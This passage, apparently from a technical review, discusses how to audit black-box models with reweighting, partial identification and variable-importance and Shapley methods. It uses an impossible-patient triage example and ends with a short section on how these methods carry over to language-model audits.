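Owen gives an example of very uneven weights. He wanted to estimate the small probability that a ten-task software project would take more than 70 days, and first simulated the project with all task times stretched fourfold. The 10,000 runs had an effective sample size of 4.9, and a single run carried 43% of the weight. Stretching only the four tasks that determined the finishing date worked much better.

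Reweighting reduces the effective sample size especially sharply in audits where the model chooses among several options. In the hotel audit described earlier, each trial showed five hotels, so a trial's weight is roughly the product of five hotel weights. If reweighting single hotels halved the effective sample size, reweighting trials of five would divide it by 2⁵ = 32, leaving about 95 of the 3,024 trials.

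One response is to soften the weights. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller discuss raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1, where 0 means no correction and 1 means full correction. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, combine several estimates that use different degrees of correction. Both papers are about fitting prediction models, but the same trade-off applies to an audit average. Softer weights reduce the noise but leave some of the audit's unrealistic mix of cases in the result.

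### Drawing realistic profiles or modelling the responses

Before running an audit, an auditor can avoid large weights by drawing the profiles from the deployment distribution, the first remedy that de la Cuesta and colleagues propose for conjoint experiments. Impossible cases then never appear, and the average response needs no weights. In the triage example, using 1,200 random draws lowers the standard error from 1.6 to 1.2 points, but only about 36 of the profiles would describe pregnant women, compared with 100 in the grid. To audit one attribute, such as sex, de la Cuesta and colleagues suggest drawing that attribute evenly and only the others from the target distribution.

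Drawing whole profiles requires the joint distribution, which is how often each complete combination occurs. If only the marginal distributions (the separate shares for each attribute) are available, the researchers propose drawing each attribute independently from its own distribution. This gives the right AMCE if there are no interactions among three or more attributes, but it brings back impossible cases. At the new hospital, about 36 of 1,200 profiles would describe pregnant patients, and about 26 of those patients would be men, children or 75-year-olds. Although impossible cases would make up only 2% of the audit, they would provide 72% of its evidence on pregnancy.

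The second remedy is for completed audits. The auditor fits a response model, a regression that predicts the audited model's output from the attributes, and averages its predictions over the target distribution. The version in de la Cuesta and colleagues includes every interaction between two attributes and assumes there are none among three or more. Under that assumption, the attributes' marginal distributions are enough to compute an average marginal component effect (AMCE). To compute the average response, the auditor also needs to know how often each pair of values occurs together.

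A standard F-test can check for three-way interactions. The estimates hardly changed when the researchers added such interactions among gender, party and four policy positions to their model of voters' choices. The researchers also reduced noise by merging neighbouring values, such as similar ages, whose effects were indistinguishable.

In the triage grid, the assumption fails because of the impossible cells. A regression with all two-way interactions, fitted to the twelve cells, estimates that pregnancy adds 60 percentage points for a woman of 30, but the true figure is 50. If the auditor weights the fit by w(x), the impossible cells get zero weight, and a simpler regression with no interactions reproduces the other seven exactly. Shimodaira's paper shows more generally that, in large samples, weighting by the ratio of the two distributions is optimal when the regression has the wrong form,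 while equal weights are optimal when the form is right.

Weights and a response model also work together. If m(x) is the response model's prediction, the combined estimate is

(mean of m(x) over real records) + (mean of w(x)[f(x) − m(x)] over the audit).

The second term corrects the mistakes of the response model, m(x). If the weights are right, it removes those mistakes on average, even when m(x) is poor. If m(x) is correct, the differences average out to zero, so errors in the weights do little harm.

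### Estimating accuracy as well as behaviour

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) uses a combination of this kind to estimate a black-box model's error at a new site before deployment. This is harder than auditing behaviour because measuring error requires true outcomes. The new site has none yet, and the original site has them only for patients whose doctors ordered the relevant test, so the method adds a weight for the chance that a patient was tested.

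Ulichney and Coston tested their combined estimate on intensive-care records from US hospitals, with a model trained at one hospital and three target hospitals whose patients differed in age or ethnicity. When they simulated the outcomes so that the true error was known, the combined estimate had the least bias at all three. Weights without an outcome model gave significantly biased estimates. At one hospital, the uncertainty was too large to show which method had the smallest overall error. In separate simulations, they let patients with the same records have different outcomes at the two sites, and every method became more biased as the difference grew. They note that whether outcomes differ in this way cannot be tested directly with the available data.

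A broken data pipeline can cause the same problem. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, studied a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. They estimated its F1-score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, without using current outcomes. The table shows the average error of their estimates.

| What changed | No correction | Importance weights |
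|---|---|---|
| More customers with low activity | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| A fault recorded zero activity for half the customers | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Reweighting worked almost perfectly when the customers themselves changed. When a fault erased their activity records, reweighting counted active customers as inactive and gave worse results than not reweighting.

Weighting audit results by how often each input combination appears in the records gives the correct rate at which the triage model marks patients as urgent, even if some records are wrong, because the model responds to what is recorded. If a fault entered "not pregnant" for everyone, the weighted results would still give the correct rate of urgent marks, but they would not show how many of those marks were right.

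### When the deployment distribution is only partly known

All these methods need some knowledge of p(x), and outside auditors often have little. OpenAI can replay its own users' conversations, but a company may choose not to share such records with outsiders, and privacy may prevent a hospital from sharing them. Joint distributions are hard to obtain even for public figures. De la Cuesta and colleagues would have preferred to use data on all candidates for Congress, but could assemble most of the attributes only for the winners.

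Reweighting is harder still for free text, because real prompts do not come from a list of cells. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues (2007), in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, estimate the ratio p(x)/q(x) directly, which avoids estimating two complicated distributions separately. Ulichney and Coston, working with patient records, instead train a classifier to tell the two sources apart and turn its probabilities into weights. Such a classifier would probably distinguish templated audit prompts from real ones almost every time, which would mean that the two sets barely overlap and no useful weights exist.

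*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) compared harmful queries with 25 rewritten versions and found that the probability of a harmful output was sensitive to wording, even when the meaning stayed the same. An estimate from one query is therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves, but estimates over many queries can predict the risk on new ones. In a factorial audit, the 100 queries per cell could be 100 different prompts, ideally modelled on real ones. The additional queries would then be informative even with a deterministic model.

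Where the inputs do form a list of cells, partial knowledge of p(x) still puts bounds on the answer. The auditor finds the lowest and highest values of Σ p(x)f(x) over all distributions consistent with the known facts. This is a linear program, and *Partial identification via conditional linear programs* (2025) develops methods for cases where the constraints are estimates. For the new hospital, each row of the following table adds one fact to those above it.

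| What the auditor knows | Lowest possible average | Highest possible average |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's responses | 10% | 90% |
| Which five cells are impossible | 10% | 60% |
| The shares of the three ages (16%, 54%, 30%) | 20.6% | 47.6% |
| At most 5% of patients are pregnant | 20.6% | 23.1% |
| Exactly 3% of patients are pregnant | 22.1% | 22.1% |

The last row determines the answer even though the auditor never learns how many patients of each age are women, because this model's output doesn't depend on sex for patients who are not pregnant. If it did, the marginal shares would leave a wide range of possible answers. The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds, an example in *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (2023), give the limits on a joint share when only the marginals are known. Here 52% of patients are female and 54% are aged 30, so women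 aged 30 could make up anywhere from 6% to 52% of all patients, and the true share is 28%.

An auditor with no figures from the new hospital could start from the original hospital's shares and assume that each is within a factor of two of the correct value. The average then lies between 18.3% and 34.8%. According to *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (2017), intervals for samples with unknown weights can be wider than necessary, and assumptions about the shape of the distribution of outcomes can narrow them.

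When real inputs are missing from the grid, an auditor who wants bounds must also limit how differently the model could behave on those inputs. *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity* (2026) takes this approach to extending treatment effects from study sites to a target population. It finds the lowest and highest effects in the target across all patterns of effects that reproduce the original data and respect stated limits. The limits have to come from outside the data. In the triage example, the auditor might assume that the output for a 50-year-old lies between those for a 30-year-old and a 75-year-old, or within 10 points of that range.

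## What models return for inputs unlike their training data

A model has no training examples of impossible patients, so its output for one depends on how it extrapolates. Statisticians have studied such outputs mainly through popular methods for explaining models, which create impossible cases as a by-product.

### Explanation methods that create new patients

Permutation importance measures how much a model relies on an input by shuffling that input's column among the records and recording how far accuracy falls. If f(xᵢ) is the prediction for record i, yᵢ the true outcome and L the loss (a measure of error, such as the squared difference between the two), the importance of input j is

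VIⱼ = Σ [L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ′)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))],

where xᵢ′ is record i with a value of input j taken from another, randomly chosen record. A partial dependence plot shows the average prediction over all N records when every one of them has the same value v of input j:

PDⱼ(v) = (1/N) Σ f(xᵢ with input j set to v).

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot leaves out the averaging and draws a separate line for each record:

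ICEᵢⱼ(v) = f(xᵢ with input j set to v).

All three methods change one input and keep the rest of the record, so they break any link between that input and the others. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy. They point out that measuring the importance of pregnancy by shuffling its values means testing the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

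Shuffling an attribute creates impossible patients, just as drawing each attribute independently does. At the original hospital in the triage example, shuffling pregnancy would assign only about a quarter of the "yes" values to women of 30. A partial dependence plot goes further and makes every patient pregnant. The triage model's average output is then 82.5%, compared with 24% when nobody is pregnant. This difference of 58.5 points is an AMCE taken over the hospital's actual mix of patients. For women of 30, the only patients who could have either value, the difference is 50 points. Starting from real records therefore doesn't keep impossible cases out if the auditor then overwrites one attribute.

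### A simulation with known coefficients

To find out how much harm this does, Hooker and Mentch generated data for which they knew the right answer. There are ten inputs, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outcome is

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0·x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + noise,

where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. All inputs have the same scale, so a larger coefficient means a more important input, and the first five should tie. In one version of the data the inputs are independent. In the other, x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9, so a high x₁ hardly ever occurs with a low x₂. The researchers generated 2,000 observations 50 times for each version. Each time they fitted a linear regression, a random forest (which averages the predictions of many decision trees) and a neural network with 20 hidden units.

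With independent inputs, all three kinds of model gave the right ranking, including the tie. With correlated inputs, only the linear regressions did. The random forests and neural networks ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, and often above x₉, even though x₉'s coefficient is 20% larger.

More data only partly corrected the ranking. In a variant where x₁ and x₂ had coefficients of 0.8, and so should have ranked below x₃, x₄ and x₅, the pair ranked too high in small samples however strong the correlation. Larger samples corrected this when the correlation was weak. When it was strong, the pair's rank fell as the sample grew but was still too high with 5,000 observations.

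Hooker and Mentch also state a theorem that explains the success of the linear regressions. For a linear model fitted by least squares, with squared error as the loss, the expected permutation importance is

E[VIⱼ] = 2βⱼ² Σ (xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ)²,

where βⱼ is the fitted coefficient and x̄ⱼ the mean of the column. Swapping in another record's value changes the prediction by βⱼ times the difference between the two values, and the expected square of a difference between two random values from one column is twice the column's variance. The only other term multiplies this change by the model's original errors. It averages to zero, because least squares leaves errors that are uncorrelated with the inputs.

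The formula doesn't include the other inputs, so their correlation makes no difference. Partial dependence and ICE plots for a linear model are likewise straight lines with slope βⱼ. A linear model still extrapolates when it predicts for shuffled records, but here the fitted plane is right even in regions without training data because the true relationship is linear.

### How a tree fills an empty corner

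A decision tree divides the space of inputs into boxes, called leaves, through a series of splits such as "is x₁ above 0.5?". Its prediction for a new point is the average outcome of the training records in the same leaf. Every possible point falls into some leaf, and every leaf contains at least one training record, so a leaf that covers an empty corner of the space must also extend into an area with data.

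Hooker and Mentch show the consequences in a smaller simulation with two inputs, again correlated at 0.9. The outcome is x₁ plus a little noise, and x₂ has no effect. The 200 training records lie close to the diagonal x₁ = x₂.

A record with both inputs at 0.9 has an outcome of about 0.9. Shuffling x₂ might move the record to x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.1, a corner with no training data. Because x₂ has no effect on the outcome, the right answer is still 0.9. Trees in a random forest do split on x₂, however, because it is a good stand-in for x₁ and each split can choose only from a random selection of inputs. In some trees, the leaf covering that corner also covers records where both inputs are high, and the tree returns about 0.9. In others, the leaf also covers records where both inputs are low, and the tree returns about 0.1. If half the trees go each way, the forest returns about 0.5. The loss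 rises, which makes x₂ appear to matter.

This mechanism does not fully explain the ten-input simulation, in which both correlated inputs mattered equally and both moved up the ranking. Hooker and Mentch suggest that the trees also split more often on these two inputs because of their combined signal, and that the extra splits make the trees more accurate near the edges of the inputs' range.

The same kind of leaf distorts partial dependence plots. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, fitted a tree with 100 leaves to 200 records along a diagonal, with the outcome x₁ + x₂². For small values of x₁, the plot was much too high because the average included the tree's overestimates for the empty corner where x₁ is small and x₂ is large.

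### Models that agree on every real patient

The running example shows how much the choice of model can matter. All three models in the next table reproduce the outputs for the seven possible cells exactly. One is an additive regression in which pregnancy adds 50 points for everybody. The other two are trees that split in different orders.

| Impossible patient | Additive regression | Tree that splits on pregnancy, then age | Tree that splits on age, then sex, then pregnancy |
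|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnant man, 30 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Pregnant child, 8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Pregnant patient, 75 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

No test on real patients could distinguish these models. A factorial audit with equal weights would show no effect of sex for the first two and an 8-point effect in favour of women for the third, due entirely to the pregnant man of 30.

*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) states formally that, for any finite range of training data, infinitely many processes agree within that range to any chosen precision and disagree arbitrarily outside it. Good accuracy on real records therefore doesn't guarantee good accuracy on shuffled ones without a further assumption. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026), a theoretical study of importance measures, adds such an assumption, "support positivity", for permutation importance, because shuffling can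 produce inputs outside the support of the data distribution.

Neural networks have no leaves, and in these simulations their errors in empty regions varied from one network to the next, whereas forests tended to repeat the same error. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 small networks on the two-input data, the variation between networks grew sharply away from the diagonal. They compare this to the large swings of a high-degree polynomial beyond the range of its data. Apley trained 50 networks on 50 fresh datasets, and many of their partial dependence plots were too inaccurate to be useful, even though the networks' accuracy was close to the theoretical maximum.

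A network's design also affects what it returns for unfamiliar inputs. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) describes three networks that fit the training range almost perfectly but depart from the true function immediately outside it. How they depart depends on the activation function (the simple function each unit applies to its input), not on the shape of the true function. Networks built from straight-line pieces can extrapolate correctly if the true function also consists of straight-line pieces and the training data show every bend. These results concern values outside the training range, so they apply by analogy to audits that use impossible combinations, where each value is familiar and only the pairing is new.

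In *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, Zhu and Apley (2025) compared three kinds of model on 10,000 records with four inputs. The data were designed so that x₁ and x₂ should be about equally important overall and x₃ less so. The correlation between x₂ and x₃ is 0.9. All three models explained about 97% of the variance in the outcome. The table gives the square roots of the permutation importances that Zhu and Apley report.

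| Model | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 2.31 | 2.32 | 1.58 |
| Boosted trees | 2.29 | 2.04 | 1.77 |
| Random forest | 2.29 | 1.87 | 2.01 |

Only the neural network gives the right pattern, and the random forest ranks x₃ above x₂. When the researchers tested the models on independent inputs, which fill the empty corners, the neural network extrapolated best and the random forest worst.

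In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeated the ten-input simulation with different software. Their random forests again overrated the correlated pair, but their neural networks did not. Even models of one type can differ, so this result does not show that neural networks are safe and forests are not.

The order changed again on real data, when the team fitted three models to the Boston Housing dataset, which has 506 entries on districts and their house prices. A linear regression with interactions between pairs of inputs was the most accurate on held-out data, with an R² (share of variance explained) of 0.92, compared with 0.85 for a neural network and 0.80 for a random forest. It was also by far the worst at extrapolating. Its importance score for the share of land zoned for large lots was about 220 with ordinary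 shuffling, but 0.72 when the researchers kept the shuffled values realistic. Many of the shuffled records presumably resembled the district that Mase and colleagues describe, with large lots and a high crime rate. For one house worth 8.8 (in thousands of dollars), the calculation of Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs, used a prediction of −1,000.

The random forest was much less affected. A forest averages outcomes from its training data, so it can be wrong about input combinations missing from that data, but it cannot predict a price outside the range of the training prices. A regression with interactions has no such limit, because it multiplies inputs together and an unusual pair can produce a very large product.

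Extrapolation does not always visibly distort partial dependence plots. Apley used boosted trees to predict from census data which of 30,162 people had high incomes. The model's partial dependence plots were nearly identical to plots that avoid regions without data. An auditor cannot know in advance whether extrapolation will distort the plots, but can compare the two kinds of plot to check.

### Repairs and the questions they answer

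Strobl and colleagues proposed conditional permutation in *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (2008). It replaces an input's value with one from a record whose other inputs are similar, whereas ordinary shuffling, which is meant to mimic the absence of the input, draws from all records. In the triage example, pregnancy values would be swapped only among women of 30, so no impossible patient would appear. With many numerical inputs, few records are similar enough to swap values. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) describes an alternative, which is to predict the input from all the others and add a randomly drawn prediction error.

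Knockoffs are artificial copies of the inputs, built so that an analyst can replace an original with its copy without changing how the inputs vary together. Refitting avoids artificial records at prediction time. The analyst trains a new model without one input, or with that input's column shuffled in the training data, and measures how much accuracy falls on real records.

These methods give correlated inputs lower scores. For linear models, Hooker and Mentch prove that conditional permutation and refitting all depend, apart from a constant factor and small errors, on

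βⱼ² Σ δᵢⱼ²,

where δᵢⱼ is the part of input j that the other inputs cannot predict. If two inputs have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9, only 19% of each one's variance remains. In the ten-input simulation, Borgonovo and colleagues calculate that the correct conditional importance of x₁ falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when it becomes correlated with x₂. That is below the 0.044 of x₇, which has half the coefficient.

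Whether this is an error depends on the analyst's purpose. Conditional permutation measures how much an input adds to what the others already reveal. Refitting measures how well another model could do without the input, which may differ from how much the audited model uses it. In Hooker and Mentch's analysis of hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high with ordinary permutation and low after refitting. They present this as a warning about ordinary permutation, but a refitted forest can infer much of the temperature from the month, so the low rank doesn't show that the original forest ignored temperature.

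Critics of the repairs have made this point for years. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, accept that most shuffled combinations will probably never occur in use, but note that conditional permutation changes the interpretation of the result. *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature*, a letter about random forests, says that high scores for correlated inputs with no effect of their own are "not outright wrong", because importance can be defined in different ways. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* says that such scores can be useful in genetics, since correlated markers may help locate the variant that matters.

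Zhu and Apley consider underrating an important input as serious a problem as extrapolating. This especially concerns them when the correlation between two inputs may later weaken, for example because people start to control them separately. An auditor who expects the deployment distribution to change has the same reason to care about an input that currently adds little.

*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) distinguishes four definitions of importance. An input may help on its own, add something to all the others, share the credit for information it has in common with them, or be necessary for the best prediction. The last definition, called structural importance, excludes any variation at combinations that cannot occur. If an auditor applies it to the twelve-cell triage model, sex is unimportant, because age and pregnancy alone determine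 the output for every real patient. Ordinary shuffling would make sex appear important, since it turns some pregnant women into pregnant men and raises their output from 0.6 to 0.9.

Accumulated local effects (ALE) are an attempt to avoid empty regions without underrating correlated inputs. The analyst divides the range of an input into short intervals. For the records in each interval, the analyst compares the prediction at its upper end with the prediction at its lower end, leaving everything else unchanged. The effect at value v is the running total of the average differences:

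ALEⱼ(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(xᵢ with input j at the upper end of interval k) − f(xᵢ with input j at the lower end)].

The inner sum covers the nₖ records in interval k, the outer sum covers the intervals up to v, and a constant centres the curve at zero. To study age, for instance, an auditor would change the ages of patients between 70 and 75 only to 70 and 75, so no retired patient would be given a child's age. In a linear model with inputs of equal variance, an input's importance based on these curves depends only on its coefficient, however strongly the inputs are correlated. In the comparison of three models above, Zhu and Apley used an ALE-based measure and got nearly the same results for all three.

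However, the method relies on small steps. An attribute such as pregnancy has only two values, so the only step from "no" is to "yes", which can still produce a pregnant man.

### Two recent proposals for detecting or limiting extrapolation

Because the repairs can take a lot of work, it helps to know when ordinary permutation is good enough. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) offers a test for random forests. For each shuffled record, the test measures the average distance to the training records that share its leaves. It compares this with the distance after shuffling a column of random numbers added to the data before training. If shuffling a real input moves records further from their leaf-mates than shuffling the random column does, the forest is extrapolating. The test calculates a p-value by repeatedly swapping the two sets of distances at random.

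In a simulation with eight inputs, two of them correlated, the p-values were at most 0.0002 for the correlated pair and mostly above 0.5 for the other six. The test also worked for a pair that was dependent but uncorrelated (the sine and cosine of the same random angle). When the correlation was only 0.25, the p-values were inconclusive, but the importance scores were barely inflated.

Foote and Krizanc treat conditional importance as the correct answer, which affects how to read their results. In one simulation, six inputs formed two correlated blocks and two inputs were independent. All eight should have tied by their coefficients, but ordinary permutation ranked the independent inputs last and conditional permutation ranked them first. A low p-value shows that the forest relied on distant records, but it doesn't show which ranking to prefer.

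The test also fails when there are many inputs, because all distances become similar. In simulations with up to 150 records, the p-values rose as the number of inputs grew towards 250. Foote and Krizanc combined 630 genes from prostate cancer patients into seven components before applying the test. An outside auditor would usually be unable to run the test, because it requires the forest itself and its training data.

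Borgonovo and colleagues try to produce better shuffled records. Their main method converts each input to a normal distribution according to its rank, predicts it from the other inputs, shuffles the prediction errors, and converts the result back. Without the conversion, some of the new records still fall outside the support. They also propose a version that uses knockoffs and two importance measures based on ALE.

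In the ten-input simulation, the first two methods came close to the correct conditional importance for linear models and neural networks, with more variation for random forests. One ALE measure gave the wrong ranking, while the other ranked x₁ and x₂ level with x₃, x₄ and x₅, as their coefficients suggest. The methods sometimes disagreed on real data. For the zoning variable in the Boston regression, the knockoff version gave an importance of 54, compared with 0.72 from the main method.

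The proofs for both shuffling methods assume that the inputs follow a Gaussian copula, which means that they have a joint normal distribution after the conversion. That may be a fair approximation for blood pressure and weight, but it cannot represent a rule that no man is pregnant, because a joint normal distribution without perfect correlations gives every combination some probability. An auditor would have to add such rules explicitly.

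### What carries over to language models

For a triage model trained only on hospital records, a pregnant man is both impossible in use and absent from the training data. A large language model's training text, however, probably mentions pregnant men in news reports on transgender patients, film reviews and thought experiments. The case may therefore fall outside the range of cases a hospital would see but still resemble text the model was trained on. Conversely, an ordinary patient described in a strange template may resemble very little of that text. Since nobody can list all the training text of a typical commercial model, an auditor can seldom tell whether a given answer involves extrapolation.

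An odd answer from a language model is also harder to explain than one from a forest, where an analyst can trace the output to particular leaves and records. A language model's answer about a pregnant man could reflect medical knowledge, a joke or a familiar plot. Anthropic similarly suspected that models that reported harmless "wrongdoing" were following the pattern of a story.

The argument that many models can agree on real cases and differ elsewhere also applies to language models, because it doesn't depend on how a model works inside. Broad training may reduce these differences, but evidence from a related kind of model suggests that it doesn't remove them. Tabular foundation models are trained on many tables, then use labelled rows from a new table to make predictions about it without further training. *TabularMath* (2026) tested one of them, TabPFN v2.5, on 100 families of tables based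 on school mathematics problems. Increasing the number of labelled rows from 128 to 2,048 raised its accuracy by 22.5 percentage points on queries similar to those rows, but by 0.4 points (confidence interval −3.4 to 3.9) on queries outside their range. Language models differ from TabPFN in many ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Some of the repairs also work well for language models. An auditor can use conditional permutation on the attributes in a prompt, because it requires realistic patient records but not the model's training data. The auditor can also change numbers in small steps, such as an applicant's age by one year at a time. Refitting is rarely practical, because an outside auditor cannot retrain a commercial language model without one attribute. TRIP has no equivalent for models without tree leaves.

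The spread between the predictions of Hooker and Mentch's 100 retrained networks was a useful sign that they were extrapolating. An auditor could look for a similar sign by giving an impossible case to several language models, or to one model in several wordings. Wide disagreement would be a reason to distrust the answers, but agreement would be a weaker reason to trust them, because language models learn from overlapping text and may give the same answer even if it has no basis in real patients.

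## Whether an impossible case can reveal which inputs a model uses

Suppose two models, f and g, return the same output for every input that can occur in use, as the regression and the two trees in the previous section did. They then have the same average output in use, the same error rates, the same gaps between groups, and the same value for anything else that depends only on their outputs for those inputs. For any f that returns 0.9 for an impossible case, there is a g that behaves identically in use but returns 0.1 for that case. The 0.9 alone is therefore not evidence about behaviour in use.

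A model's output on an impossible case is evidence of which inputs it uses if the auditor has grounds for ruling out some of the other explanations for that output. For example, an auditor who knows that a triage model adds a fixed number of points for pregnancy, whatever the patient's sex, can learn that number by marking a male patient as pregnant and seeing how much the score changes. Without that knowledge, the test shows only how the model scores pregnant men.

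In one sense, a program uses an input if changing that input alone changes the output for at least one combination of the other inputs. An impossible case can prove this, as the pregnant man in the triage grid does for the pregnancy field. But a hospital usually wants to know whether the input affects the output for its own patients, and a program can use an input in the first sense even if it never affects the output for any of them.

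### Credit for an output that never changes

Mase and colleagues give a small function in which the two meanings come apart:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = x₁x₂(1 − x₃)

Each input is 0 or 1, and the combination (1, 1, 0) cannot occur. A loan application could have this structure if x₁ records whether the applicant has a mortgage, x₂ whether they have a credit card, and x₃ whether they have at least two credit accounts. Nobody can have a mortgage and a credit card but fewer than two accounts, while the other seven combinations are all possible. The function returns 1 for the impossible combination and 0 for the other seven, so in use it behaves the same as a program that always returns 0.

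Shapley values divide the difference between the outputs for a target and a baseline among the inputs. The analyst starts from the baseline, switches the inputs to their target values one at a time, records each change in the output, and averages over all possible orders. Let v(S) be the output when the inputs in the set S have their target values and the others their baseline values. With d inputs, the Shapley value of input j is

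φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out j. For the target (1, 1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0, 0), there are six orders:

| Order of switching | Change from x₁ | Change from x₂ | Change from x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| x₂, x₁, x₃ | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Each of the other four | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1/6 | 1/6 | −1/3 |

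Only the first two orders pass through the contradictory application, (1, 1, 0), so all the nonzero contributions come from those two. The values add up to zero because the target and the baseline have the same output. According to this explanation, the mortgage and the credit card raised the applicant's score and having two accounts lowered it, although no real applicant's score depends on any of the three. If the function returned 50 for the contradictory application, the attributions would be 50 times as large, and every real score would still be 0.

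### Setting an input by hand

One defence of impossible inputs, in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019), is based on causation. The paper distinguishes a person's real characteristics from the values entered into a program. A clerk can type "yes" in the pregnancy field of a man's record even though he cannot become pregnant. The entered values cause the output, so changing one is a true intervention on the program and requires no theory of how sex, age and pregnancy are related in the world.

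The dispute is over how to define v(S) when the baseline is the average output over the data, not a single record. Janzing and colleagues set the inputs in S to the target's values and draw the others from all records, whether or not the combination makes sense:

Interventional: v(S) = average of f(x_S, X_rest), with X_rest drawn from all records

The alternative is to draw only from records that match the target on S:

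Conditional: v(S) = average of f(X) over records where X_S = x_S

(Some papers call the first version marginal or off-manifold and the second observational or on-manifold. The manifold is the region where real data lie.)

Janzing and colleagues compare the interventional and conditional methods on the program f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. The inputs are always equal, and 0 and 1 are equally likely. For the record (1, 1), the output is 1, which is 0.5 above the average. The interventional method credits all 0.5 to x₁. The conditional method credits 0.25 to each input, because learning that x₂ is 1 reveals that x₁ is also 1. Janzing and colleagues regard the credit to x₂ as a flaw, since the program never uses x₂.

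A second program, g(x₁, x₂) = x₂, agrees with the first on both possible inputs. Interventional values distinguish the two programs because the method also tests them on (1, 0) and (0, 1). Conditional values are the same for both. Impossible inputs can therefore show which field a program reads. This would matter if a law forbade the program to read x₂, or if x₁ and x₂ might stop being equal, but the people assessed today get the same result from either program.

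Mase and colleagues call permutation importance a "one way diagnostic" because small effects are easier to interpret than large ones. If shuffling an input barely changes a model's accuracy, the input probably matters little to the predictions. A sharp fall could mean that the input matters, but extrapolation can also cause it. Even so, a model can give fair answers on synthetic points without giving fair answers on real ones. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* with two income models that made the same prediction for 98.5% of people, although the interventional Shapley value for sex was zero in one of them.

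Editing one input field is also different from changing a person's circumstances, because a real change can affect several inputs at once. Someone who takes a second job, for instance, changes both their income and their working hours. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) notes that interventional Shapley values explain the prediction program but ignore real-world causal relationships among the inputs, and it proposes a third version that includes them.

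### Keeping to realistic inputs

For the loan function above, all conditional values are zero because every real record has an output of 0. These values accurately describe the function's behaviour in use.

Frye and colleagues built a test in which the correct explanation was known. They generated 10,000 records with 20 inputs each. In 99% of the records, all 20 inputs were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five inputs were readings of the opposite value. A model learned to detect these outliers with perfect accuracy. The researchers counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong if the first five inputs did not receive the five largest Shapley values. Interventional explanations were wrong a quarter of the time with very little noise and two thirds of the time at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often.

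The errors arose because the interventional method combines parts of different records. It often mixes readings of 0 with readings of 1, which turns ordinary records into outliers. The model was arguably right to flag them, so the errors do not reflect bad extrapolation. The interventional method is poorly suited to some tasks, especially detecting combinations that do not belong together.

Conditional values have the opposite weakness because they describe the data as much as the model. If a model predicts as well as the data allow, v(S) is the probability of the outcome given the inputs in S. Frye and colleagues checked this with a random forest that predicted LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. The conditional values matched those they got by training a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of inputs and measuring the gains in accuracy. Two accurate models that work very differently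 would therefore get similar explanations. This need not matter to an auditor interested in behaviour in use, since the two models also behave similarly.

Conditional values are also difficult to estimate in practice. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) shows that they are highly sensitive to sparse data. Suppose each of a patient's measurements is unique in the dataset. Whichever measurement the analyst reveals first, the only matching record is the patient's own, so that measurement gets the entire difference between the patient's prediction and the average. Averaged over all orders, every input gets equal credit, including any that the program does not read. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) supplies confidence intervals for average conditional importance, which at least show how uncertain an estimate is.

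### True to the model or true to the data

In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out that interventional and conditional values generally agree only when the inputs are independent. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that the choice between the two methods depends on the question, and give one example for each.

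In the first example, a rejected loan applicant wants to know what to change. The researchers trained a logistic regression to predict default, and let each hypothetical applicant set up to ten inputs to their average values, in order of their Shapley values. The predicted risk fell much faster when applicants followed the interventional ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because moving an input to its mean in a logistic regression changes the log odds by exactly its interventional Shapley value. The example also assumes that applicants can change one input at a time. Some of the edited applications may describe people who could not exist, and advice based on them could be impossible to follow.

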